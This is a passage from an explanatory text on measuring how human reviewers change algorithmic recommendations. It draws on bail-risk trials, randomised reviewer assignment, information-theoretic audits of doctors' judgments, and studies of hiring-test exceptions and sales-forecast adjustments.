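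The method assumes that the printout affected arrestees only through the judge's decision on bail. If a judge told an arrestee about a high risk score and the arrestee behaved differently as a result, the groups would no longer be comparable. The analysis also ignores other conditions the judge could set, such as drug testing or monitoring.

Comparing the judge with the PSA acting alone is harder, because the PSA never decided a case. The many cases where the two agree drop out of the comparison, since both make the same mistakes. Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge allowed a signature bond, the records show who was right. They don't show this where the judge required cash bail against the PSA's advice, which happened in 9.4% of cases without the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the most and least favourable results for the PSA in these cases, then used the cases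 with the printout to narrow the range.

Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, with or without the printout. The differences in mistaken signature bonds were generally not significant. The overall comparison depends on how bad each mistake is. For new violent crime, the judge alone did better than the PSA if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and it did not favour the PSA at any weighting tested.

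The judge's freedom to depart from the PSA therefore seems to have spared some arrestees unnecessary bail. The trial didn't show that seeing the PSA helped the judge choose when to depart from it. The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found was to provide the PSA only for arrestees with several high scores, which would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point. They also had Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have since overtaken, decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs, and it too was harsher than the judge. These results come from interim data on one judge, so they can't show how much judges vary.

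Imai and colleagues used the same data to ask which arrestees the PSA affected. They call a case safe if the arrestee would behave well whatever the judge decides, preventable if he would offend only if released, and risky if he would offend either way. A useful tool should make the judge more lenient in safe cases and stricter in preventable ones. Nobody can observe which group an arrestee belongs to, because that would require seeing him both released and detained. If detention never makes an arrestee more likely to offend, the researchers can use the trial to work out whether the PSA made the judge stricter or more lenient in each group. To estimate by how much, they must also know everything that influenced both the judge and the arrestee's later behaviour. They doubt that they do, since the judge sometimes heard about jobs and families that their data omit, so they tested how much such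 omissions could matter. They found tentative evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

The Dane County printout combined risk scores, criminal history and a recommendation, so the trial measured their joint effect. The judge might have responded to the information about the arrestee or to the recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the two effects with a natural experiment that relies on a change in the law instead of a researcher assigning cases.

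Kentucky already scored each arrestee from 0 to 24 for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. Court officers told judges over the phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

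Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points after the law from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. As a check, Albright compared cases just below the high-risk line with cases just above it. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail 6.5 points more often just below the line, partly because they heard "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. The recommendation seems to have added the extra 6.2 points for these marginal cases, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate just above the line.

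The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so part of this effect may come from judges responding to a prediction they had not used before. Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that cutoff changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges who began considering the levels because of the law responded to them as other judges did, judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). After correcting for the remaining 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30–40% for marginal cases.

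The 80% is uncertain, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. But lenient bail also rose by about 15 points among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Their low risk was already obvious, so the judge should have learned almost nothing new from hearing the official risk level.

If recommendations worked only by improving judges' predictions, this one should have had little effect, since most judges already knew the risk level. Albright suggests that it made mistakes less damaging to judges personally. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the law recommended release. Albright concludes that algorithms can change decisions through people's preferences as well as their predictions. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes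 or avoid having to give a reason.

Under any of these explanations, judges may have changed their decisions without changing their view of the defendant. The legislature had also chosen which risk levels would lead to a recommendation of leniency, so some of the influence came from legislators who never saw the cases. An office that wants to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the recommendation in its own system can randomly assign each case to be reviewed with neither, with the prediction alone, or with both.

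### When the experiment changes the reviewer

The Dane County analyses assume that showing the judge a recommendation in one case doesn't affect her decisions in other cases. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. A judge who sees recommendations in only half of cases may ignore them to treat everyone consistently. She may also learn the tool's patterns and apply them to cases where she sees no recommendation. Either habit would make the tool look less influential than it would be if she saw its recommendations in every case.

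In one of their models, a person's responsiveness is the probability that she adopts a recommendation she would otherwise have disagreed with, and it rises with her exposure to advice:

responsiveness = *b* + *a* × share of cases with a recommendation

Suppose *b* is 0.2, *a* is 0.4, and following every recommendation would raise the share of denials by 30 percentage points. When reviewers see recommendations in half of cases, their responsiveness is 0.4, and showing a recommendation raises denials by 12 points. If the office then shows recommendations in every case, responsiveness rises to 0.6 and the effect to 18 points, so the experiment would have understated the effect of the full system by a third.

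The error can also go the other way. In another of Raji and Liu's models, people have a limited capacity to act on warnings and respond less as they see more of them. Showing recommendations in half of cases would then overstate their effect when they are shown in every case. In a third model, people respond less after seeing the tool make mistakes. An office that assigns "grant" and "deny" at random risks causing this. Unless we know which model applies, we can't correct an experiment's result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

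Raji and Liu simulated alternative versions of the Dane County trial with several judges who behaved according to these models. Changing how often each judge saw the PSA changed the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results show how much the design could matter if the models are right, but they aren't evidence that the real judge behaved this way.

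Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign of it. Their test reshuffled which cases came with the PSA printout but kept the share of cases with it at about half. Raji and Liu point out that such a test therefore can't detect an effect of the share itself.

One remedy is to randomise reviewers instead of cases, so that some always see recommendations and others never do. The office then observes people working with the full system. But reviewers differ in strictness and skill, and with only two of them, the office could not separate the AI's effect from those differences. An office with 40 reviewers could make the comparison, though less precisely than if it randomised thousands of cases.

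Responsiveness may also change with time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour. They propose measuring four effects at any given point in a trial:

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Immediate | People seeing advice for the first time, against people who have never seen it |
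| Habituation | People who have always seen advice, against people seeing it for the first time |
| Global | People who have always seen advice, against people who have never seen it |
| Skilling | People who have just lost advice after always seeing it, against people who have never seen it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose advice raises reviewers' accuracy by four points at first, but habituation later lowers it by six, so the global effect is a loss of two points. An office that tested the system for one day would adopt it. An office that measured only the global effect might abandon it, when it could be better to find out why reviewers stop checking. The skilling effect is how much better or worse using the system has made people at deciding alone. If accuracy without advice is 80% for reviewers who have never used the system and 74% for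 those who have just lost it, the skilling effect is a loss of six points.

To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some reviewers to see advice throughout the trial, some never to see it, some to start seeing it at different times, and some to begin with it and lose it at different times. In week six, for example, the office could measure the immediate effect of advice by comparing reviewers who had just started seeing it with those who had never had it, since both groups would have spent the same number of weeks on the job.

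Dividing reviewers into so many groups leaves fewer in each, which makes the estimates less precise. The design also assumes that the system stays the same throughout and that one reviewer's exposure doesn't affect another's decisions. These assumptions fail if the office updates its model during the study or if reviewers warn each other about its mistakes.

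## Randomly assigning cases to reviewers

An office can also vary who reviews the AI system's recommendations. If software sends each claim to a reviewer at random, every reviewer gets a similar mix of claims, with recommendations from the same system. Any difference in their results beyond chance must then come from the reviewers. Nobody has to hide, reverse or plant a recommendation, so the office can run this test on live claims.

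### Separating real differences from chance

Suppose 20 reviewers each decide 500 randomly assigned claims and grant about half of them. Even if all 20 applied identical standards, their grant rates would differ a little, because some would happen to receive stronger claims. If *p* is the grant rate and *n* is the number of claims per reviewer, the standard deviation that chance alone produces is

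chance spread = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.24 percentage points

The office can remove this from the spread it observes:

real spread = √(observed spread² − chance spread²)

If the observed spread is 5 points before the office introduces an AI system, the real spread is √(5² − 2.24²), or about 4.5 points. If the observed spread falls to 2.5 points afterwards, the real spread falls to about 1.1 points. Two randomly chosen reviewers would differ by about 5 points on average before the change and by just over 1 point after it.

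Twenty reviewers are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the real spread is roughly 3 to 7 points before and 0 to 3 points after, so the differences between reviewers have probably shrunk and may have vanished. The office also needs many claims per reviewer, because with only 100 each, chance alone would produce a spread of 5 points and the office would have no evidence that its reviewers differed.

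The spread could also fall for reasons other than the AI, such as the office retraining its staff or receiving easier claims in the same months. To check whether the AI caused the fall, the office could show recommendations for a random half of each reviewer's claims and compare the spread in the two halves.

### What a small or large spread means

A small spread can mean that the reviewers all approve every recommendation, as Reviewer C does, or that they are all experts who override the same wrong ones. In either case, they would differ only by chance. In the example, the 4.5-point spread before the AI arrived suggests that the reviewers did not apply a common standard then, but they may since have learned one from the system. To tell which explanation is right, the office has to see what reviewers do when a recommendation is wrong.

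Reviewers can also differ greatly even when their grant rates are the same. In the invented office, A, B, C and D each grant 500 of the 1,000 claims, because their overrides are split evenly between grants and denials. The spread of their grant rates is zero, but their accuracy ranges from 80% to 94%. An office should therefore also compare override rates, and accuracy where it knows the right answers.

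A large spread between reviewers shows that they influence decisions, but it may also mean that whether a claimant is paid depends arbitrarily on who reviews the claim. Suppose one reviewer grants 60% of claims and another grants 40% of similar ones. Swapping them would change the decision on at least 20% of claims, so the counterfactual sensitivity of decisions to the choice between them is at least 20%. If each claim has one right answer, one of them is wrong whenever they would disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 20%.

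The true figure could be much higher than 20%, because two reviewers can grant the same number of claims but disagree about which ones to grant. The office can measure the true figure directly by having both reviewers independently decide the same sample of claims.

### Learning from strict and lenient reviewers

Differences between reviewers can also help with selective labels. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 80 miss court or commit a new crime. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 105 do. Since the two groups of defendants were alike to begin with, the lenient judge's 100 extra releases led to 25 extra cases of misconduct:

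misconduct rate of the extra releases = (105 − 80) / (900 − 800) = 25%

The strict judge's own records could never show this, because she detained people like these.

The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release every defendant the strict judge would release, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. If the lenient judge would instead detain 50 people whom the strict judge would release, and release 150 whom the strict judge would detain, the 25 extra cases are the number from the 150 minus the number from the 50. The 25% then isn't the misconduct rate of any actual set of defendants.

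Real judges may not be this consistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review describes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who used random assignment and differences in judges' leniency to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The stricter judges in that study detained additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest.

### Sixty-two judges and a risk score

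Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether bail judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. They studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention when the new-arrest score was 6, in about 16% of cases, and release in the rest.

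The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report listed the scores, the recommendation and the facts they were based on, along with details the tool didn't use, such as whether the defendant was homeless.

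A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared her with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores:

gap = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate among people the tool would have released

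Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested for a new crime. A judge who differs from the tool only in how many people she releases has a gap of zero. A positive gap means she chose worse than the tool would have.

The judge detained some people whom the tool would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues needed the misconduct rate for everyone below a given score, including those people. If one judge had released everyone below that score, her records would show that rate for all defendants, because random assignment makes her defendants typical. Where no judge had done so, they estimated the rate that such a judge's records would have shown.

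Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct rates of 11%, 12% and 13%. The line then reaches 14% at full release, the estimated misconduct rate under a rule that releases the entire low-scoring group. They repeated this for a range of scores and joined the results to get an estimate for the tool at every release rate the judges used.

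Without differences between randomly assigned judges, the data would have been consistent with any share of judges from 0% to 98% doing worse than the tool. The range is this wide because anywhere from none to all of the detained defendants might have offended if released.

| Who is released | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| People the judges released | 83% | 15.9% |
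| People the tool recommended releasing | about 84% | 13.8% (estimate) |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% (estimate) |

The judges' decisions led to misconduct rates that were on average 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) than they would have been if the tool had made the decisions at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues add, in the abstract on the *Review of Economic Studies* website, that the better judges also outperformed the tool on fairness, measured by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to offend.

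The 90% figure describes the judges as a group. An average judge had about 610 cases and released about 510 people, so her misconduct rate has a margin of error of roughly three points, which is larger than the average gap. Some judges will therefore look better than the tool by luck. Angelova and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model of how judges' true gaps are distributed, which increased the share of judges who did worse than the tool. But luck didn't explain all the differences between judges, since those who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

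They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This claim is much less certain. If 14.7% of all defendants would have offended and 15.9% of those released did, then only about 9% of the detained would have offended, and judges would have been detaining people who were far safer than those they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, which becomes about six points for the detained because they are a small group, so the detained could easily have been as risky as everyone else.

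Releasing everyone would increase misconduct from about 13 to about 15 cases per 100 defendants. The table might suggest a reduction because the misconduct rate among people released would fall, but more people would be released.

### Why some judges did better

To look for explanations, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to have done worse than the tool with the rest. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and had similar release rates at each level of risk. They also gave similar weight to the facts the tool used, so the difference in performance seems to lie in how they used information the tool didn't use.

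A statistical model that imitated each group, using only the tool's inputs, supports this. The two imitations performed almost identically, but the real judges in the higher group did better than their imitation, and those in the lower group did worse than theirs. However, the researchers had sorted the judges by the same misconduct rates they then compared, so luck in the sorting could account for part of this difference.

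The written reports suggest what the lower group got wrong. These judges were less willing than the higher group to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct.

The lower group may also have reacted to irrelevant events. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, the lower group's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the higher group's barely changed. The graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the lower group's rate about 12 points down in the second shift.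 Misconduct among the people released did not detectably fall. However, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about six points, roughly as large as the difference itself.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the lower group reported giving more weight to race when deciding whether to require money bail, while the higher group reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. Experience, politics and legal training did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the higher group, but this was the only clear relationship among several personal characteristics tested, and testing several makes a chance finding more likely.

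If these explanations are right, an office could improve its reviewers' overrides by teaching them which facts outside the system's inputs matter. Telling them all to change how often they override would help less, because the better and worse judges overrode at similar rates.

### Conditions and checks

Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that studies relying on differences between decision-makers have to assume some things that a randomised trial guarantees by design. An office using this method should check five conditions.

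Assignment has to be random in practice. The judges in the city worked rotating shifts, and night-time arrests may differ from daytime ones, so Angelova and colleagues compared only judges who could have received the same cases. They then checked that defendants' recorded characteristics did not predict which judge they got. An office can run the same check, and should also look for claims that changed hands. If reviewers pass difficult claims to a senior colleague, the analyst should count each claim under the person who first received it. Otherwise, the senior colleague will seem more error-prone than she is.

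Each reviewer needs enough cases for a reliable individual score. Angelova and colleagues left out judges with fewer than 100 cases, and even the remaining judges had too few. An office that cannot collect enough cases should report how much its reviewers vary and avoid ranking them.

Reviewers must also affect the outcome only through the decision being studied. The bail study may not satisfy this assumption. Judges in the higher group were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If those conditions prevented misconduct, these judges may have changed how people behaved instead of choosing safer people to release. One check is to compare misconduct rates between judges for defendants whom nearly every judge releases. If the rates vary by more than chance would explain, the judges are affecting behaviour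 through something other than the release decision.

Consistent leniency is the condition reviewers are most likely to break. A judge who is lenient in drug cases but strict in violent ones breaks it, so an analyst can test it by ranking reviewers separately for each kind of case. The condition also implies that judges with the same release rate have the same misconduct rate, and that misconduct does not fall as judges release more people. In the city, judges with similar release rates had very different misconduct rates, and misconduct did not rise with leniency.

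These results would undermine the simple two-judge calculation, but Angelova and colleagues need only the average relationship between release and misconduct to continue up to full release, so judges can rank defendants differently. To rely less on this assumption, they extended the relationship only as far as the most lenient judge and considered every possible outcome for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

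Finally, a comparison is fair only if the outcome measures what reviewers are supposed to achieve. The law in the city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might reasonably worry more about violence than missed court dates. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. The method would be harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may also consider punishment and deterrence.

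### Why the Dane County trial pointed the other way

In the Dane County trial, the PSA risk tool alone would have made worse bail decisions than the judge, but a similar tool in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better than most judges. Both findings can be true because the two studies addressed different questions.

Angelova and colleagues asked whether the judge or the tool chooses better when both release the same number of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked what would happen if the PSA's recommendations, unchanged, replaced the judge's decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. A tool can be better than a judge at ranking people by risk and still make more mistakes because its threshold is too strict.

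Take an invented group of 100 arrestees, of whom 20 would offend if released without cash bail:

| Who decides | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Offenders released without it | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 25 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Tool, at its own threshold | 36 | 22 | 6 | 28 |

This tool would do better than the judge in a study that matched their release rates, but worse in one that used the tool's own threshold. In the mid-Atlantic city, the choice of method would have mattered less on average, because the tool recommended releasing about the same share of defendants as the judges did.

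The strict threshold is consistent with the trial's finding that the PSA's extra mistakes were mostly recommendations of unnecessary cash bail. But a strict tool that ranked people well should also have missed fewer offenders than the judge, and the trial found no clear evidence of that. So the PSA may have been no better than the judge at ranking people, or the data may have been too limited to show an improvement.

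The trial and the city also differed in their judges and in what those judges knew. The trial's results come from one judge. If one judge in ten can beat a tool, finding one who does is not very surprising. She also had information from the police, and sometimes from lawyers, that was not in the PSA. In the city, prosecutors were almost never at the hearing and judges had usually decided before it began, so they had less chance to learn something the tool had not used.

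The studies also counted decisions differently. In Dane County, an arrestee required to pay cash bail fell into the stricter category even if he paid and went home. Angelova and colleagues counted a defendant given cash bail as released if he paid and detained if he could not. A judge's results therefore depended partly on how well she guessed what defendants could afford, while the tool's simulated releases involved no such guess. More than a third of the people released in the city had a money condition, so some of the judges' poor results may come from the use of money bail rather than from misjudging risk. The lower group did particularly badly when it set money bail, which fits this explanation.

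The tools may have differed in quality. The city developed its tool using data on local defendants and updated it several times. The PSA relies on just nine factors, including age and criminal history. Neither study tested the other's tool, so the two studies can't show which was better.

Researchers could test the threshold explanation with the existing Dane County data. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can evaluate rules that nobody used in the trial, such as requiring cash bail only for the riskiest 25% of arrestees by PSA score. If that rule still did worse than the judge, the threshold could not be the whole explanation. The judge's skill or additional information would then become more likely reasons.

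## Testing whether the reviewer adds information

A reviewer who has information the AI system lacks, or who reasons better from the same file, can make the final decision more accurate than the recommendation. To test for this, an auditor can compare how well she guesses the right answer from the recommendation alone with how well she guesses it when she also sees the reviewer's decision. If seeing the decision doesn't improve her guesses, the reviewer added no information, no matter how many recommendations he changed.

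### Counting the information in bits

Statisticians call this quantity the conditional mutual information between the decision and the right answer, given the recommendation. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The information a reviewer adds is the average fall in uncertainty when the auditor learns the decision:

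information added = *H*(truth, knowing the recommendation) − *H*(truth, knowing the recommendation and the decision)

In the invented office, 10% of recommendations are wrong, for grants and denials alike, so the recommendation leaves *H*(0.10) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Reviewer A approves 940 recommendations, of which 50 (5.3%) are wrong, and overrides 60, of which 50 (83.3%) are wrong. The uncertainty is 0.300 bits after an approval and 0.650 bits after an override, which gives an average of

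0.94 × 0.300 + 0.06 × 0.650 = 0.321 bits

A therefore adds about 0.15 bits per claim (0.469 − 0.321). Her decisions remove nearly a third of the uncertainty left after the recommendation.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations among approvals | Wrong recommendations among overrides | Information added | Best accuracy from recommendation and decision together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3% | 83.3% | 0.15 bits | 94% |
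| B | 10% | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| C | 10% | no overrides | 0 | 90% |
| D | 2.7% | 30.8% | 0.10 bits | 90% |

Unlike B's random overrides, D's help identify the system's errors. When he disagrees with the system, the chance that the system is wrong rises from 10% to 31%. That is still below half, so his decisions can't raise accuracy above 90% unless someone looks at the claims again. If the office sent his 260 disagreements to a specialist who was always right, the specialist would correct 80 of the 100 errors and accuracy would reach 98%.

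The measure doesn't depend on whether the reviewer's decisions tend to be right or wrong. A reviewer who knew every right answer and always entered the opposite would score 0.469 bits, the maximum. The measure also can't fall below zero, so in a real sample even B would probably score slightly above zero by chance. An auditor needs a way to tell a small real contribution from chance.

### Swapping judgments between matching cases

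Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised such a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, and it is harder for the reviewer to pass. A recommendation of "grant" doesn't show whether the system found the claim obvious or borderline. A reviewer who spots the borderline claims from the same recorded data adds information to the recommendation, but a better program could do the same. Alur and colleagues therefore test whether human judgments help predict the outcome once we know everything the algorithm could use.

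The auditor pairs cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible. Within each pair, she swaps the two human judgments with probability one half, then counts how many judgments are wrong. She repeats this many times. If the people knew nothing beyond the recorded data, it shouldn't matter which case in a pair received which judgment, and the real judgments should do no better than the shuffled ones. The share of shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the real one, with ties broken at random, is in effect the test's *p*-value.

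Suppose an algorithm cannot distinguish two patients. A doctor hospitalises one and sends the other home, and only the hospitalised patient turns out to need urgent treatment. Swapping the decisions would make both wrong. Luck could explain one such pair, but not a long run of them.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted hospitalisation as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted discharge as a mistake if the patient died or came back within 30 days.

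| Who decides | Patients hospitalised | Accuracy | Share of patients with bad outcomes who were hospitalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Hospitalise if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Hospitalise if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors were less accurate than either rule, mostly because they hospitalised nearly everyone to avoid missing a dangerous bleed. Yet they passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs, 42 swaps would have increased mistakes, two would have reduced them, and 956 would have made no difference. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, the other 44 pairs should have split about evenly, and the chance of a result this lopsided would have been below one in 1,000.

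The doctors could, for example, ask whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. No algorithm trained on those nine facts alone could have captured everything the doctors knew, though one with access to fuller medical records might have. The test shows only that the doctors had extra knowledge and doesn't measure how useful it was.

### What the test assumes

The paired cases must be similar enough that a person with no other information would treat them the same way. When Alur and colleagues used all 1,808 possible pairs, 265 did not match exactly, so a doctor who treated the two cases in one of those pairs differently might have been responding to the recorded difference. Exact matches are rare in systems with hundreds of inputs, and the researchers say their method does not extend naturally to such systems.

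The test may also fail to find information because the sample is too small. With 100 pairs of patients, only six swaps mattered. Five of them favoured the doctors, and the *p*-value was 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test also assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome. This holds for a benefit claim, since denying it doesn't affect whether the claimant met the rules. It is less likely to hold in a hospital, where an admitted patient may receive a procedure he wouldn't have had if sent home. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited in their data because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and because they could see which discharged patients returned.

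The assumption fails completely when the purpose of a decision is to change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied five advisors at Georgia State University who worked with software that flags students at risk of dropping out. Five kinds of intervention the advisors logged were statistically related to students' later results, even after the researchers accounted for the recorded data. But if advising students to see their instructor raises grades, that relationship would appear even if advisors chose the students at random. And if an advisor helps students with family emergencies, her help may be correlated with low grades even though it raised them.

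Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on students, interventions and results can't settle which explanation is right, so they also read the advisors' notes, which described students' finances, career plans and personal circumstances. Together with the statistical results, the notes make it plausible that advisors used knowledge the software lacked. The researchers estimate that about two in three interventions plausibly drew on such knowledge, but these interventions only met a necessary condition for expertise, so some may not have involved any.

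### Information that goes to waste

Measuring information in bits treats all uncertainty alike, but an office cares how much harm its mistakes do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it would reduce expected losses if used as well as possible. A reviewer's decisions are therefore worth the best result achievable with both the recommendation and the decision, minus the best result with the recommendation alone. If the office cares only about accuracy, A's decisions are worth four percentage points and D's are worth nothing.

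D's judgments become valuable if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a wrong denial counts for five points and a wrong grant for one. The system makes 50 errors of each kind, for a total of 300 points. D makes 100 of each, so following him instead would double the total to 600. But if the office used him only as a check on denials, granting whenever he would grant and otherwise following the system, the total would fall to 190, more than a third below the system's.

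Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, applied this approach to existing data. Radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays added value to the predictions of all five AI models tested, and each model added value to the reports. The researchers checked both against blood tests. In a task about spotting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions alone offered about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people's unaided judgments offered about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments offered only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions offered alone.

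Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce this waste. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. For a model that used facts the participants couldn't interpret, an ordinary explanation of the prediction reduced their errors by 5.9 percentage points. When the display also highlighted where the model had information people tended to miss, the reduction was 6.9 points. The researchers designed the task so that the model's predictions would add information, so the gain in an ordinary workplace could be smaller.

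### Exceptions made by hiring managers

Employers faced the same question before today's AI systems. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule the ratings. An exception was the hiring of a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one.

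The firms wanted workers who would stay, since half left within about three months and all spent their first weeks in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter. But among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were about 6% shorter.

A manager might have made exceptions because her green applicants were unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red applicant did, and yellows passed over for a red applicant stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow applicant stayed about 4% longer, though that difference could be due to chance.

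The data didn't include job offers, so in some apparent exceptions the green applicants may have turned the job down. But the pattern held where there were at least as many green applicants as vacancies. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes, and not only because they knew more. Their results are still consistent with managers who, like D, had some insight into applicants but made too many exceptions.

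### Aims that the record leaves out

A manager might also accept a shorter stay in return for a better worker. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that exceptions led to more productive hires. Without that second measure, the managers could have defended every exception by citing a quality nobody had recorded.

Such a defence is sometimes correct. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined over 60,000 sales forecasts at four British-based companies where planners could adjust a computer's figures. At three of the companies, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, and downward adjustments helped more than upward ones, which were often too optimistic. At the fourth, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the error from 32% to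 65%.

The retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would keep the shops from running out, rather than how much would sell. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 even if 500 was the most likely level of sales. Comparing their forecasts with sales therefore counted a sensible safety margin as an error. But the planners had never worked out how large the margin should be, or checked whether their adjustments left the shops with too much stock or too little, so they didn't know whether the adjustments were achieving their aim.

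In courts, the missing aims may include the deterrence and retribution that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention, and in benefits offices they may include fairness or mercy. A benefits reviewer might accept a late claim from someone who missed the deadline while in intensive care. If the auditor's answer key is based on a strict deadline, her decision will count as an error. Alur and colleagues warn that failing their test is not an argument for automating a decision, because there may be moral reasons to want a person to make it.

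The decisions alone don't show which kind of reason a reviewer had. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models a hiring manager who may depart from a recommendation because she learned something in the interview or because she wants something the company doesn't. The second reason could be compassion or prejudice, and the log would record either as an override.

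An office can narrow the possibilities by deciding beforehand which aims reviewers may pursue, then checking for the results those aims should produce. For example, if reviewers excuse late claims out of mercy, people with similar reasons for being late should receive similar treatment, whoever they are. To check this, the office needs reviewers to record their reasons when they override. When Fildes and Goodwin surveyed companies, 69% said they kept such records for forecast adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

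## Measuring the human share with entropy

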